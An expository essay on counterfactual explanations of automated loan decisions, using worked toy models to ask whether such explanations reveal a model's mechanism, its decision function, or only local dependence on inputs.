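# Whether black-box counterfactual explanations reveal a model's reasoning or only its decision boundary

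## Counterfactual explanations and why they need no access to the model's internals

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision states what would have had to be different about a case for the decision to go the other way. In the usual example, a bank uses a computer model to assess loan applications and refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The bank tells her that she would have been offered the loan if she had earned £45,000. This gives her information she can use, and the bank doesn't have to show her the model or explain how it works.

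The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who proposed that organisations give such statements to anyone a computer makes a decision about. Companies that took up the idea include IBM, Accenture, Vodafone South Africa and Google, which released a tool with counterfactuals in September 2018, according to *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, the University of Oxford's account of the effects of its own research. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) describes counterfactual explanations as widely used to interpret and audit machine learning systems. It is much less clear whether anyone can learn from them how a model reasons.

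### A loan model with two inputs

Suppose the bank's model takes only two inputs, an applicant's yearly income and her savings. Her score is one point for every £1,000 of income plus three points for every £1,000 of savings, and the bank lends if the score meets a threshold of 60. (The numbers are invented, and a real lender would use many more inputs.) The applicant earns £30,000 and has £5,000 in savings, so she scores 30 plus 15, or 45, and is refused. With an income of £45,000 and the same savings, she would score 60 and get the loan.

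Many real systems have the same two stages, though the step from score to decision can be more complicated. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a lender may grant credit to someone with a fairly high estimated probability of default if the interest rate is high enough to make up for it. The decision is therefore separate from the prediction, and a counterfactual explanation like the one in the bank's letter concerns the decision. In the small model, raising the applicant's income to £44,000 lifts the score from 45 to 59 but doesn't change the decision.

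The whole model can be drawn on graph paper, with income on the horizontal axis and savings on the vertical axis, so that every possible applicant is a point. The points that score exactly 60 form a straight line from £20,000 on the savings axis to £60,000 on the income axis. This line is the decision boundary. The bank refuses everyone below it and gives a loan to everyone on or above it. The applicant is below the line, and the extra £15,000 of income in the bank's letter would move her point right until it reached the line. Raising her savings to £10,000 would move her point up to the line, so the bank could equally truthfully have written "had your savings been £10,000".

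Most decision boundaries are less tidy than this one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary a person might picture after reading a counterfactual explanation next to that of a random forest, a common type of model that pools the answers of many small decision trees. With the random forest, someone who follows the advice and then goes further in the same direction can be refused again. Mittelstadt gave a simpler example in the University of Sydney's *Could Counterfactuals Explain Algorithmic Decisions Without Opening the Black Box?* (2018), an interview with all three researchers. An applicant is told that an income of £35,000 would have got him the loan and assumes that any higher income would too, but the model refuses incomes above £40,000 because of a change in tax bracket.

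A model's decision function maps every possible input to an output. If the only outputs are yes and no, someone who knew the entire decision boundary and which side was which would know the entire function. A single counterfactual explanation gives a person one point on the other side of the boundary from their own.

She needs only black-box access to find such a point. With it, she can submit inputs and see the outputs, but cannot see the weights (the numbers that training set inside the model, here the one and the three) or the activations (the intermediate values the model calculates on the way to an output). An outsider with black-box access to the loan model could submit the same applicant with an income of £31,000, then £32,000, and so on. The fifteenth query, at £45,000, would bring the first approval. He would then know something true about the model without knowing that it awards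 points. He would not need to see the score either. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), it is common to derive counterfactual explanations from the final labels alone.

### The proposal of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell

Wachter and colleagues' 2017 definition is more general than the loan letter. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score *p′* if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible, giving the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs, a phrase they borrow from the philosophy of counterfactual statements. They also think several close worlds will often be more helpful than the single closest one, since the smallest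 change may involve something the applicant cannot alter.

They defend the word "because" in that definition with an argument from the theory of knowledge. If a person believes *p*, and would stop believing it were some other fact *q* false, then, they argue, *q* serves as an explanation of her belief. The loan letter applies the same reasoning, with the model in place of the believer. They are careful to limit this claim. If someone trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust whether or not Capricorns are in fact trustworthy. In the same way, the bank's letter is about the bank's model, and the applicant can draw no conclusion from it about whether people on £45,000 repay their loans. The account also leaves out the train of thought that led from the star sign to the trust.

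Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand why a decision was reached, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. A rejected applicant who learns that her income made the difference can check whether the bank has the right figure, when she might otherwise have to go through every record it holds on her. If the figure is right, she can judge whether a pay rise would make it worth applying again. To contest the decision or plan a new application in this way, she only needs to know that the decision depends on her income. The first aim is vaguer, because "why" can mean which facts mattered or how those facts led to the refusal. Wachter and colleagues held that none of the three aims required an explanation of the model's internal logic.

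Wachter and colleagues had several reasons for wanting to leave the model closed. They were writing during a dispute over whether European data-protection law gave people a right to an explanation. One objection to such a right was that companies have an interest in keeping their models private, because disclosure could reveal trade secrets, expose other people's data, or help applicants game the system. A counterfactual explanation reveals much less, but Wachter and colleagues made this conditional on reasonable limits to how many a company must provide. The condition makes sense only if enough counterfactuals would start to reveal the model.

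Complexity was another obstacle. Neural networks of the time (models made of many layers of simple connected units) could have more than ten million weights, and even the toy network that Wachter and colleagues trained on law-school records had 941. They noted that human working memory holds around seven items, and doubted that a faithful account of such a system's logic could ever mean much to a layperson. They also worried that a legal duty to provide one might rule out many standard methods.

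Researchers already dealt with a model's complexity by fitting a simple model to it in the neighbourhood of a single case and showing people the simple model. Wachter and colleagues tried this on an invented score curve with one input, and the fitted straight line sloped upwards or downwards depending on how wide a stretch of the curve it had to cover. The line that followed the curve most closely at the starting point gave a score of −10 at an input of −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. The counterfactual answer, an input of 2.15, was correct because it came from the curve itself. They granted that a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the local slope.

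The phrase "without opening the black box" describes the applicant's position better than the bank's, since the bank owns the model and can use everything in it. Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals with the kind of optimiser that trains neural networks. It follows the slope of the model's output, which made the search fast but ordinarily requires the weights. Once a counterfactual has been found, anyone who can submit two applications, one at £30,000 and one at £45,000, can check it without the weights. Wachter and colleagues also suggested that companies open interfaces through which individuals or outside auditors could request counterfactual explanations or compute their own.

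Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, also found it attractive that counterfactual explanations neither limit the model's complexity nor require its disclosure. But they warned that such explanations are "far more complex and subjective than they appear". Each explanation mentions some features and omits others, and in the loan model the bank decides whether the letter mentions income or savings.

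### An earlier version for documents

The idea is older than the loan letter. Martens and Provost (2011), in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, a working paper that became an article in *MIS Quarterly*, considered advertisers who did not want their ads next to pornography or hate speech. Software sorted web pages into acceptable and objectionable, and the people who ran it had to answer for its mistakes. The journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, defines an explanation as a minimal set of words: removing all of them changes the page's class, but removing only some of them does not. The explanation for one page had six words, including "adult", "enter" and "welcome". Such sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age, which may explain "welcome".

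Martens and Provost treat the classifier simply as "a function from documents to classes", so their definition, like the later one, fits a model of any type. They also passed over the internal steps because, for a statistical model, a trace of those steps usually amounts to applying a formula to the data, which gives a score with no justification.

Wachter and colleagues called this the closest prior work in machine learning but thought it was limited to documents, since it only deleted words. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reject that reading as a mistake and extend the framework to data of any type. Provost is an author of both the original work and the extension, so he has some stake in the matter, but the objection looks right to the extent that deleting a word and raising an income are both changes to an input. Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that, with either version, it is easier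 to find what causes a decision inside a computer system than to find causes in nature, because one can change the input, run the system again and look at the result.

### The function and the steps

Wachter and colleagues observed that "explanation" had usually meant an attempt to convey an algorithm's internal state or logic, whereas counterfactuals "describe a dependency on the external facts" that led to the decision. They called this distinction crucial. It rests on the difference between what a model computes and how it computes it, which simple addition can illustrate.

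The loan model adds the applicant's 30 points for income to her 15 points for savings. One program could do this by starting at 30 and adding one fifteen times to reach 45. Another could add in columns, as children learn to do on paper, adding 0 and 5 to get 5, then 3 and 1 to get 4, which also gives 45. If her income rises to £45,000, she gets 45 points for it. The counting program then counts from 45 to 60. The column program adds 5 and 5, writes 0 and carries 1, then adds 4, 1 and the carried 1 to get 6. Both programs get 60, and the bank lends.

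The two programs have the same decision function, meaning they give the same output for every possible applicant, so the letter about £45,000 is equally true of both. Their mechanisms, meaning the internal variables and steps that produce the output, are different, since one has a carried digit and the other does not. Timing the programs might distinguish them, because counting takes longer when the savings are larger, but black-box access as used here includes only outputs.

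If "reasoning" means mechanism, then the applicant cannot tell from the letter which of the two reasoned about her. The proposers mostly accepted this. Wachter said in the 2018 interview that counterfactuals "don't explain why something happened, but they explain what happened". A moment later, however, she described "what happened" as the question of why a person did not get the loan, and Mittelstadt spoke of revealing a small bit of the decision's rationale. The 2017 text is similarly inconsistent. It offers counterfactuals as a way to convey some of the rationale, then concludes that they may not be enough where the rationale or the working of the system matters.

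Other researchers have claimed more. Martens and Provost promised an understanding "of the workings of the classification models" as well as of single decisions. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish counterfactuals about one case from global ones about the whole system, and hold that the global kind "shed light on a system's overall reasoning process". Perhaps both claims are sound if "workings" and "reasoning" are defined loosely enough. But the method was adopted because it doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it is fair to ask whether one explanation, or even a great many, can reveal anything about them. An auditor needs an answer before writing that a model reasons in a certain way, though an applicant correcting a wrong income figure does not.

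## Deciding what the explanation is meant to show: dependence, function or mechanism

If the bank's letter is accurate, the refused applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 and the same £5,000 in savings. She might conclude that her income affected the decision. An auditor with the same letter might conclude that the bank lends to anyone with her savings who earns £45,000 or more, and a journalist might write that the model adds up points for income and savings. All three conclusions are true of the loan model, but the letter supports only the applicant's.

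Her conclusion is a dependence claim, which is a claim that changing a given input while holding the others fixed changes the decision in some stated case. The two queries that check the letter also establish her claim if they go to the model that made the decision and that model always gives the same answer to the same application.

The auditor has made a function claim, which concerns the decision function over a whole range of inputs, including applications nobody has submitted. A model that refuses the highest earners, like the one in Mittelstadt's example, could answer both queries the same way as the loan model. To establish his claim, the auditor has to either submit every application in the range or have some reason to think the model behaves regularly between the ones he has tried. If the bank accepted only whole thousands of pounds, up to £100,000 for each input, there would be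 10,201 possible applications and he could submit them all. A model with thirty yes-or-no inputs would have more than a billion possible combinations.

The journalist's sentence is a mechanism claim, because it is about how the model reaches its output. Even all 10,201 answers would not establish it, since a program could look them up in a table without doing any addition. The evidence has to come from inside the model, either from readable code or from experiments on a neural network's activations. Someone who knew every step could work out the model's answer to any application, and so could also settle the auditor's and the applicant's claims.

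Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which of these claims an explanation has to support.

### Causes among the inputs

The argument that showing dependence is enough relies on the account of causation in the philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), which *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) applies to machine learning. According to Woodward, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible change to X would change Y while every other variable in the set stays fixed. The change must be an "ideal intervention", which sets X from outside, cuts it off from whatever normally determines it, and affects Y only through X. Such interventions are hard to make in people's lives, where a pay rise may also let an applicant save more, but easy on a loan form. Changing the income box from 30,000 to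 45,000 changes nothing else on the form, so comparing the model's two decisions is close to a perfect experiment. By Woodward's test, the applicant's income was a cause of the refusal.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also say that a counterfactual explanation identifies what caused a decision, but they mean only causes inside the system and say they are not trying to add to the philosophical debate about causation. They define an explanation as a minimal set of inputs, as Martens and Provost did for words, but they reset the inputs to other values instead of deleting them. Whoever produces the explanation chooses these values in advance, often using the average.

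This choice can change the answer. Suppose the average applicant earns £40,000 and has £8,000 in savings. Resetting the refused applicant's income to the average gives her 40 plus 15, or 55 points, and resetting her savings gives her 30 plus 24, or 54. Neither is enough, but resetting both gives her 64 and she gets the loan. On this definition the explanation is income and savings together, whereas Woodward's test, which allows any possible value, makes each of them a cause by itself. The two results don't conflict because they concern different changes to the inputs of the same model, so a dependence claim is incomplete unless it specifies the change.

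Fernández-Loría and colleagues also show that dependence claims can capture what a popular alternative, weighting each input by its importance, cannot. They imagine a system with three inputs, A₁, A₂ and A₃, all equal to 1, which approves a case if its score is at least 1. The score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, which comes to 22. A widely used method called SHAP divides the credit for this score among the inputs and gives A₃ the most, 10 against 6 for each of the others. But setting A₃ to zero never changes the decision, whatever the values of the others. Reversing the approval requires setting both A₁ and A₂ to zero. Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score fixes this problem, giving weights of a half, a half and zero. However, a second system with a score of A₁ × A₂ gets the same weights for A₁ and A₂. Counterfactual explanations distinguish the two systems, because setting either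 input to zero is enough to reverse the second system's approval.

So a correct counterfactual always contains some causal information. Even when a decision changes only if income and savings change together, we can treat the pair as a single variable that passes Woodward's test. But the counterfactual may leave out other causes, because most methods look for the nearest one and omit inputs that would reverse the decision only at a more distant value. If either £5,000 more in savings or £15,000 more in income would reverse a bank's decision, and the bank reports only the nearest change measured in pounds, it will mention savings and leave out income, although both are causes.

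That omission is harmless, but others are not. If the model also took an applicant's race as an input, and changing race alone would have reversed some refusals, the bank could define distance so that a change of race always counted as further than a change of income or savings. Every letter it sent would be true, but none would mention race. An applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know that race played no part in her refusal, either alone or in combination with something else. That is a claim about the function, because it denies a dependence for every combination of values. Checking it for a model with twenty inputs would mean trying 1,048,575 groups of inputs, most of them with a great many possible values, so the search may not be feasible for a large model.

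Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, have a milder case of the same problem. A 65-year-old is refused a loan that he would have got if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more. They stipulate that age weighed most in the decision. The counterfactual about debt and income gives him something he can do, but it hides the main reason. They conclude that counterfactual methods don't provide the direct reason for a decision, only "modal information to understand the decision boundary", meaning what would have happened in other possible cases. The example depends on the stipulation, because neither counterfactual shows that age weighed most. Making that claim about a real model requires a definition of weight and evidence from more than two cases.

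### The demand for a general rule

White and d'Avila Garcez accept Woodward's account of causes but think counterfactuals alone explain little. In their example, Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate earning $32,000, is refused a loan and learns that he would have got it on $35,000. This is compatible with a model in which salary has no effect until it reaches exactly $35,000, and also with one that would have accepted $34,000 if he had enrolled on an MBA. He doesn't know how much his salary counted compared with his age, whether its effect is gradual or sudden, or how it interacts with anything else. White and d'Avila Garcez call this a "shallow" causal explanation, and ask the reader to imagine physicists offering a few such statements in place of the governing equations.

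They also complain that Wachter and colleagues gave no philosophical argument for turning a condition on knowledge into a form of explanation. Woodward's account of causes fills part of that gap by giving a reason to think the letter reports a cause. But Woodward requires more of an explanation than of a cause. An explanation of Y's value must state the value of X and give a generalisation, at least approximately true, that relates changes in X to changes in Y. The generalisation must yield the actual outcome and be right about at least one intervention that would have produced a different outcome.

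Both halves of this requirement are necessary. An old example in the philosophy of science shows what goes wrong when a generalisation has no counterfactual to support it. Every man who regularly takes birth-control pills avoids pregnancy, and a particular man takes them, so he will not become pregnant. The deduction is sound, but it doesn't explain why he avoids pregnancy, since he would have done so without the pills. For the loan, a suitable generalisation would be "with £5,000 in savings, the bank lends at £45,000 or more". It correctly predicts a refusal at £30,000 and a loan at £45,000. The bank's letter contains those two cases but not the rule that links them. Most readers will infer a rule themselves, which is perhaps why the letter seems to explain so much, but with Mittelstadt's model they would infer the wrong one.

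White and d'Avila Garcez want the rule to be a causal equation that gives the model's output as a function of its inputs, at least for cases close to the one in question. They point to two methods that fit such an equation to the model's answers near a single case, as Wachter and colleagues had tried with a straight line. These are the well-known LIME and their own CLEAR, which also finds counterfactuals and checks the equation against them. In one example, a neural network uses a person's details to estimate the probability that they earn more than $50,000. It gave one person a probability of 0.26, which rose to 0.57 when marital status was changed to married. CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61, and its report lists the difference of 0.04 as an error.

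They describe such an equation as revealing direct causal relationships that the system has learnt. This isn't a claim about mechanism, because the equation's only variables are the inputs and the output, and someone with black-box access could check it. For the loan model, an exactly correct equation would hold equally for the program that counts and the program that adds in columns.

Generalisations also differ in quality. Christopher Hitchcock and Woodward argued in 2003 that one explanation is deeper than another if its generalisation lets us correctly answer more questions about what would have happened had things been different. The rule about applicants with £5,000 in savings lets us answer such questions about income. The rule that income plus three times savings must reach £60,000 is deeper because it lets us answer them about both inputs. But a list of all 10,201 applications and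 their outcomes would let us answer just as many, and few people would call it a good explanation. So the number of correct answers can't be all that matters.

The list lacks, among other things, a description at the right level. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel, which an image classifier labelled "banana". The classifier got the picture right when the shovel was red or blue. One could explain the mistake by giving the colour values of several thousand pixels, or by saying that the picture was mostly yellow. The second explanation is better because it probably covers other pictures in which different pixels are yellow. But anyone who infers a rule about yellow pictures from one recoloured shovel is making a function claim, and would need to try more pictures to support it.

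### The demand for the mechanism

Some philosophers of science think that even a perfect equation can fail to explain what it describes. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change from a starting condition to an end condition. They take their examples from biology, where explaining how one nerve cell signals to another means showing which parts are involved, what each does and how their activities fit together.

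In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predicted the shape of a nerve impulse remarkably well. The equations described how easily ions cross the cell's membrane as the voltage changes, but not what in the membrane brings this about. Craver later argued that the equations therefore fell short of a full explanation, and that biologists supplied what was missing when they worked out how ion channels open and close. Hodgkin and Huxley had warned that the equations' success was no evidence for the particular mechanism they had in mind. Likewise, a causal equation fitted to a loan model can predict the model's decisions without describing the mechanism that produces them.

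An auditor cannot work out from a program's decision function what would have happened if the program, rather than the application, had been different. This is one answer to a sceptic who says that a program, unlike a nerve, leaves nothing else to know once the auditor has the whole function and can predict every decision. Suppose a fault makes the column program lose its carried digit. For the applicant on £45,000 it then adds 45 and 15 and gets 50, and the bank refuses her. The counting program cannot fail this way because it has no carried digit. The bank could not learn of this difference from a list of the decisions both programs make in normal working order. By Hitchcock and Woodward's own measure, a correct account of the mechanism goes deeper than the function, because it can be used to answer more questions.

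Woodward's test for causes can apply to a program's internal variables, because the test is relative to a choice of variables. If the variables are income, savings and the decision, income is a direct cause of the decision. If the score is added, income is no longer a direct cause, because changing income makes no difference to the decision while the score is fixed at 45. Income now affects the decision through the score. Someone who accepts Woodward's whole account can therefore still look for the mechanism by including internal variables, but this requires a way to intervene on them, which black-box access doesn't provide.

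In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin mainly criticized building a second, simpler model to explain a black box's outputs. She wrote that such explanations "must be wrong", at least some of the time, because if the second model always matched the first, people could use the second instead. The second model might also agree with the first on the available data while relying on different inputs, since inputs such as age and criminal record tend to be correlated.

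Both of these complaints are about the decision function, although Rudin is often read as asking for the mechanism. A second model that errs on some cases, or that relies on age where the original relies on criminal record, will give a different output from the original on some possible input. Her remedy does provide the mechanism, since she recommends starting with a model simple enough for people to follow. The first complaint does not apply to the bank's letter, which reports the loan model's own answer without using a second model. If the model would have approved the applicant on £45,000, the letter's statement is true, however little else it conveys.

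### The case for ignoring the mechanism

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan took nearly the opposite view of mechanism in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The paper is about attribution methods, which give each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. One of its axioms, "implementation invariance", requires a method to give identical attributions for any two models with the same decision function, like the two loan programs. They reasoned that a network may have more adjustable numbers than it needs to represent a function, so training might settle on different values depending on where it started. In their view, if two networks give every applicant the same decision, an applicant's explanation should not depend on which of them training produced.

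"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proposes that two networks should receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input. It criticises methods that pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer, because some of these can give different attributions for two such networks. The paper's own method, integrated gradients, adds up the slope of the output as the inputs move gradually from a neutral starting point to their actual values. In practice the computation uses the network's weights, but the slope is a property of the function, so the result is the same for any equivalent network. An explanation can therefore be computed from a model's internals without explaining the model's mechanism.

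Counterfactual explanations fit the axiom of implementation invariance. If two models agree on every input, the nearest change that reverses a decision is the same for both, given the same measure of distance. Sundararajan and colleagues would consider this a virtue, while a mechanist would take it as proof that counterfactuals leave out the mechanism. Both can be right, because the axiom governs how to assign credit to inputs. It would conflict with the mechanist's view only if someone added the claim that an explanation need do nothing else.

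Explanations that misdescribe the mechanism can also be defended on the grounds that scientists use them on purpose. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the ideal gas law, which falsely treats the particles of a gas as if they never interacted but still explains why a balloon swells as it rises. At low pressure and high temperature the interactions make almost no difference, and leaving them out helps people see what does. Some philosophers have argued that LIME's simple equations do the same for a complicated model, by leaving out what doesn't matter near one case and drawing attention to what does. If so, Rudin's objection is too broad, because it would also apply to the gas law.

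Sullivan agrees that an explanation is not at fault merely for being false. She objects that the defence covers what these methods aim at but not whether they succeed. She compares the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres but that nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplification shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the Dutch later removed it. To separate good simplifications from bad ones, she suggests testing whether the explanation matches the model's output on every input, or whether the inputs it treats as irrelevant can be removed without changing the decision. On the evidence she cites, LIME and similar methods do poorly. In experiments from 2019, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85 per cent of the time, and in 2020 researchers built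 classifiers for which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the most important feature.

She holds that counterfactual explanations also simplify, even though each one is true of the model, because someone has to select a few from a very large number. The bank's letter, which mentions only income, shows how demanding a good test of what was left out would have to be. If removing the applicant's savings means setting them to zero, her score falls from 45 to 30 and the bank still refuses her, so savings appear irrelevant. Yet she would have got the loan with £10,000 in savings. A test that only removes inputs therefore misses one that the applicant had too little of.

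### Disagreements about facts and about a word

Suppose the bank published the code of both programs and all 10,201 decisions. Everyone above would then agree on what would have happened to the applicant at any income, and on which program has a carried digit. They could still disagree about whether the original letter explained her refusal. Fernández-Loría and colleagues would accept it as an explanation, White and d'Avila Garcez would call it shallow, and it would fail Craver's standard. No experiment on the loan model could settle this disagreement, because it is about what "explanation" means or what an applicant ought to receive. It can still have consequences, for instance where a law requires an explanation without defining one.

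White and d'Avila Garcez partly concede this when they allow that a data scientist may want the full equation, while a bank customer may only want to know which features affected the decision most. Other questions in the dispute do have factual answers, such as whether people infer the right rule from a few cases. Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested a version of this in 2021 with a system that advised on insulin doses. Compared with people who saw no explanation, people who saw two example cases with each piece of advice were no better at identifying the factor that mattered or at predicting what the system would do. People who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the system, possibly because each rule applied only to a single decision. The result counts against relying on isolated examples, but it gives only limited support for using rules.

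Whether knowing the mechanism would help with claims about the function is also a factual question. An auditor of the small loan model would hardly need to know it, since he can submit every possible application. With thirty inputs he can't, and the steps inside the model may be his best evidence about cases he will never test. Someone who reads in the code that the program only adds points and compares the total with 60 knows, without querying it, that no applicant will lose her loan by earning more.

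## Finding one counterfactual and reading it correctly

With the two-input loan model, anyone who has the formula can read a counterfactual off a graph. For most models someone has to search for one, and the choices made in the search affect which inputs appear in the letter. A slightly larger model shows how. Suppose a second bank awards one point for every £1,000 of income and two for every £1,000 of savings, takes off ten points if the applicant lives in a postcode it has flagged, and lends at 60 points or more. With money in thousands of pounds, it approves an application if

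income + 2 × savings − 10 × flagged postcode ≥ 60

where the last input is 1 for a flagged postcode and 0 for any other. An applicant with an income of 40, savings of 8 and a flagged postcode scores 40 + 16 − 10, or 46, and the bank refuses her.

Raising her income to 54 would get her the loan, and so would raising her savings to 15. Changing only her postcode to an unflagged one would give her 56 points, which is still a refusal, but she would then need an income of only 44 or savings of only 10. The bank therefore has four true counterfactual explanations of the same refusal, and it wants to send her one.

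### The search formula

Wachter and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Call the applicant's real data *x*, an altered version *x′*, the model's output for the altered version *f(x′)* and the output we want *y′*. The search looks for the *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ (*f(x′)* − *y′*)² + *d(x, x′)*

The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and the second is the distance between *x′* and the applicant's real data. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. The search starts with a low λ, finds the best *x′*, then raises λ and repeats until the model's output is close enough to the target.

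Suppose the refused applicant has a target of 60 points, only her income can change, and each extra £1,000 adds 0.1 to the distance. With λ at 0.001, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best answer is to leave her income at £40,000. With λ at 0.01, the best answer is £49,000, which gives her 55 points. It rises to £53,500 at 0.1 and £53,950 at 1, approaching £54,000 without reaching it, so someone has to decide when to stop. Wachter and colleagues also trained a network to estimate diabetes risk from eight measurements, and looked for changes that would give particular women a risk score of 0.5. The counterfactuals they printed had scores of 0.51, which is close enough for a risk score. But a loan applicant with 59.95 points is still refused, so the bank has to round the income up.

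For the distance, they suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, or MAD, and adding the results. The MAD measures how much people typically differ on that input. If five customers have incomes of 25, 30, 40, 50 and 90, the median is 40. Their distances from it are 15, 10, 0, 10 and 50, and the median of those distances, 10, is the MAD. If the richest of the five earned 900, the MAD would still be 10, whereas the standard deviation would jump from about 23 to about 346. Dividing by the MAD makes a change count for less if customers vary a lot in that input, so a £10,000 change in income adds as much to the distance as an equally ordinary change in savings.

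The formula fails for an input like the postcode. If fewer than half the customers live in flagged postcodes, the median and the MAD are both zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The usual remedy is a separate distance for such inputs. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026), which still scales numbers by the MAD, describes adding the two distances, with optional weights, as a common choice. Here the bank sets the distance for a change of postcode at 1.5. The table gives the distance for each change at two possible values of the savings MAD, with the income MAD at 10.

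| Change that gets her the loan | Cost if the savings MAD is 4 | Cost if the savings MAD is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 54 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Savings from 8 to 15 | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| Unflagged postcode, and income from 40 to 44 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Unflagged postcode, and savings from 8 to 10 | 2.0 | 1.75 |

The bank's letter gives an income of 54 as the way to get the loan in the first case and savings of 15 in the second.

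Minimizing the sum of the scaled changes also tends to change only one or two inputs. In this model, when the savings MAD is 4, gaining a point takes a smaller scaled change in income than in savings, so the search changes only income. If the bank squared each scaled change before adding, two moderate changes would give a smaller total than one large one, and the nearest counterfactual would be an income of about 48.5 with savings of about 10.7. Wachter and colleagues preferred the unsquared sum partly because people find a single change easier to understand.

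### Searching with gradients and searching with queries

Wachter and colleagues ran their search with Adam, an optimiser also used to train neural networks. In training, Adam adjusts the weights and keeps the data fixed, and in the search it does the reverse. Both follow the gradient, which in the search is a list of slopes showing how fast the output changes with each input. For the loan score, the slopes are 1 for income and 2 for savings. For a neural network, a single calculation running backwards through the layers gives the slopes for all the inputs, however many there are. This method requires access to the weights and an output that changes smoothly. A random forest's output moves in jumps, with a slope of zero in between, so the gradient gives the search no direction.

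Someone who can only submit queries has to find the direction by trial. If the bank reveals scores, he can change each input a little, which takes one extra query per input. If it reveals only yes or no, most small changes produce the same answer. He can still find where the decision changes along one input. Knowing that the applicant fails on 40 and passes on 80, he tries the halfway point, 60, and gets a yes, then 50 and gets a no, and continues with 55, 52, 53 and 54. Eight queries, including those at 40 and 80, give him the answer to the nearest thousand. This works because the bank's decision changes only once between 40 and 80. If it changed three times, halving the interval would still lead him to one of the changes, but possibly not the nearest.

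General methods can search over several inputs at once using only the model's answers. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, lists several, including genetic algorithms. *CERTIFAI* (2019) describes a genetic algorithm that starts from randomly generated candidates on the other side of the decision boundary and imitates natural selection, keeping those nearest to the original from one round to the next.

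None of these methods is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual, a point that *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) makes about all five query-only methods it compared. Following the gradient has a similar weakness, because it can lead to a point that is better than its surroundings but worse than another further away. Wachter and colleagues therefore started the search from several random points and kept the best result. With access to the model itself, this problem can be avoided for some types of model. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) that for linear models and some other standard types, the search can be written as a convex program, which a computer can solve efficiently without getting stuck at such a point.

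In a typical letter, the claim that an income of 54 would have changed the decision deserves more trust than the claim that this was the smallest sufficient change. An outsider can check the first claim with two queries, but to check the second, he would have to rule out every smaller change.

### What one flip proves

Once the two queries have confirmed the letter, the applicant knows that the bank's decision depended on her income, given her savings and her postcode. Her postcode also mattered, though she may conclude otherwise because the letter doesn't mention it. With an unflagged postcode she would have needed an income of 44 instead of 54, so the flag raises the income she needs by £10,000 a year. The figure in the letter already includes that increase.

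An auditor could miss it too. If he resubmits her application with only the postcode changed, it is refused again, because it scores 56 points. For a neighbour with the same savings and an income of 46, changing the postcode alone would reverse the decision, since she has 52 points with the flag and 62 without it. But her nearest counterfactual is an income of 54, at a distance of 0.8 against 1.5 for the postcode, so her letter also mentions only income. A letter can therefore omit a feature even when changing that feature alone would have reversed the decision.

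Which dependence a letter reveals depends on how distance is measured. If banks scale distance by how much their own customers' data vary, two banks could use the same rule and send the same applicant different letters because the savings of one bank's customers vary more. Barocas and colleagues give a similar case, in which one lender's data make an extra year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income and a competitor's data make it equivalent to $10,000. They call this scaling "somewhat arbitrary" from the applicant's point of view, since she can't tell from how much other people's savings vary how hard it would be to save. They would prefer to measure the money, effort or time a change requires, but these differ from person to person and the bank doesn't know them.

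The figure of 1.5 for the postcode has even less justification, because the bank made it up. If the bank had chosen 0.9, changing the postcode and raising income to 44 would total 1.3, less than the 1.4 for income alone, and the first applicant's letter would mention the postcode. The neighbour's letter would still mention only income, but if she earned 44 instead of 46, it would mention only the postcode. Artelt and colleagues object that this kind of instability is unfair, because two people in nearly the same position may get very different advice.

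As with race, a bank could keep postcode out of its letters by treating a change of postcode as a large distance. It might mean well, since nobody should have to move house to get a loan. But Barocas and colleagues warn that applicants who hear only about things they can change may come to believe the outcome was under their control.

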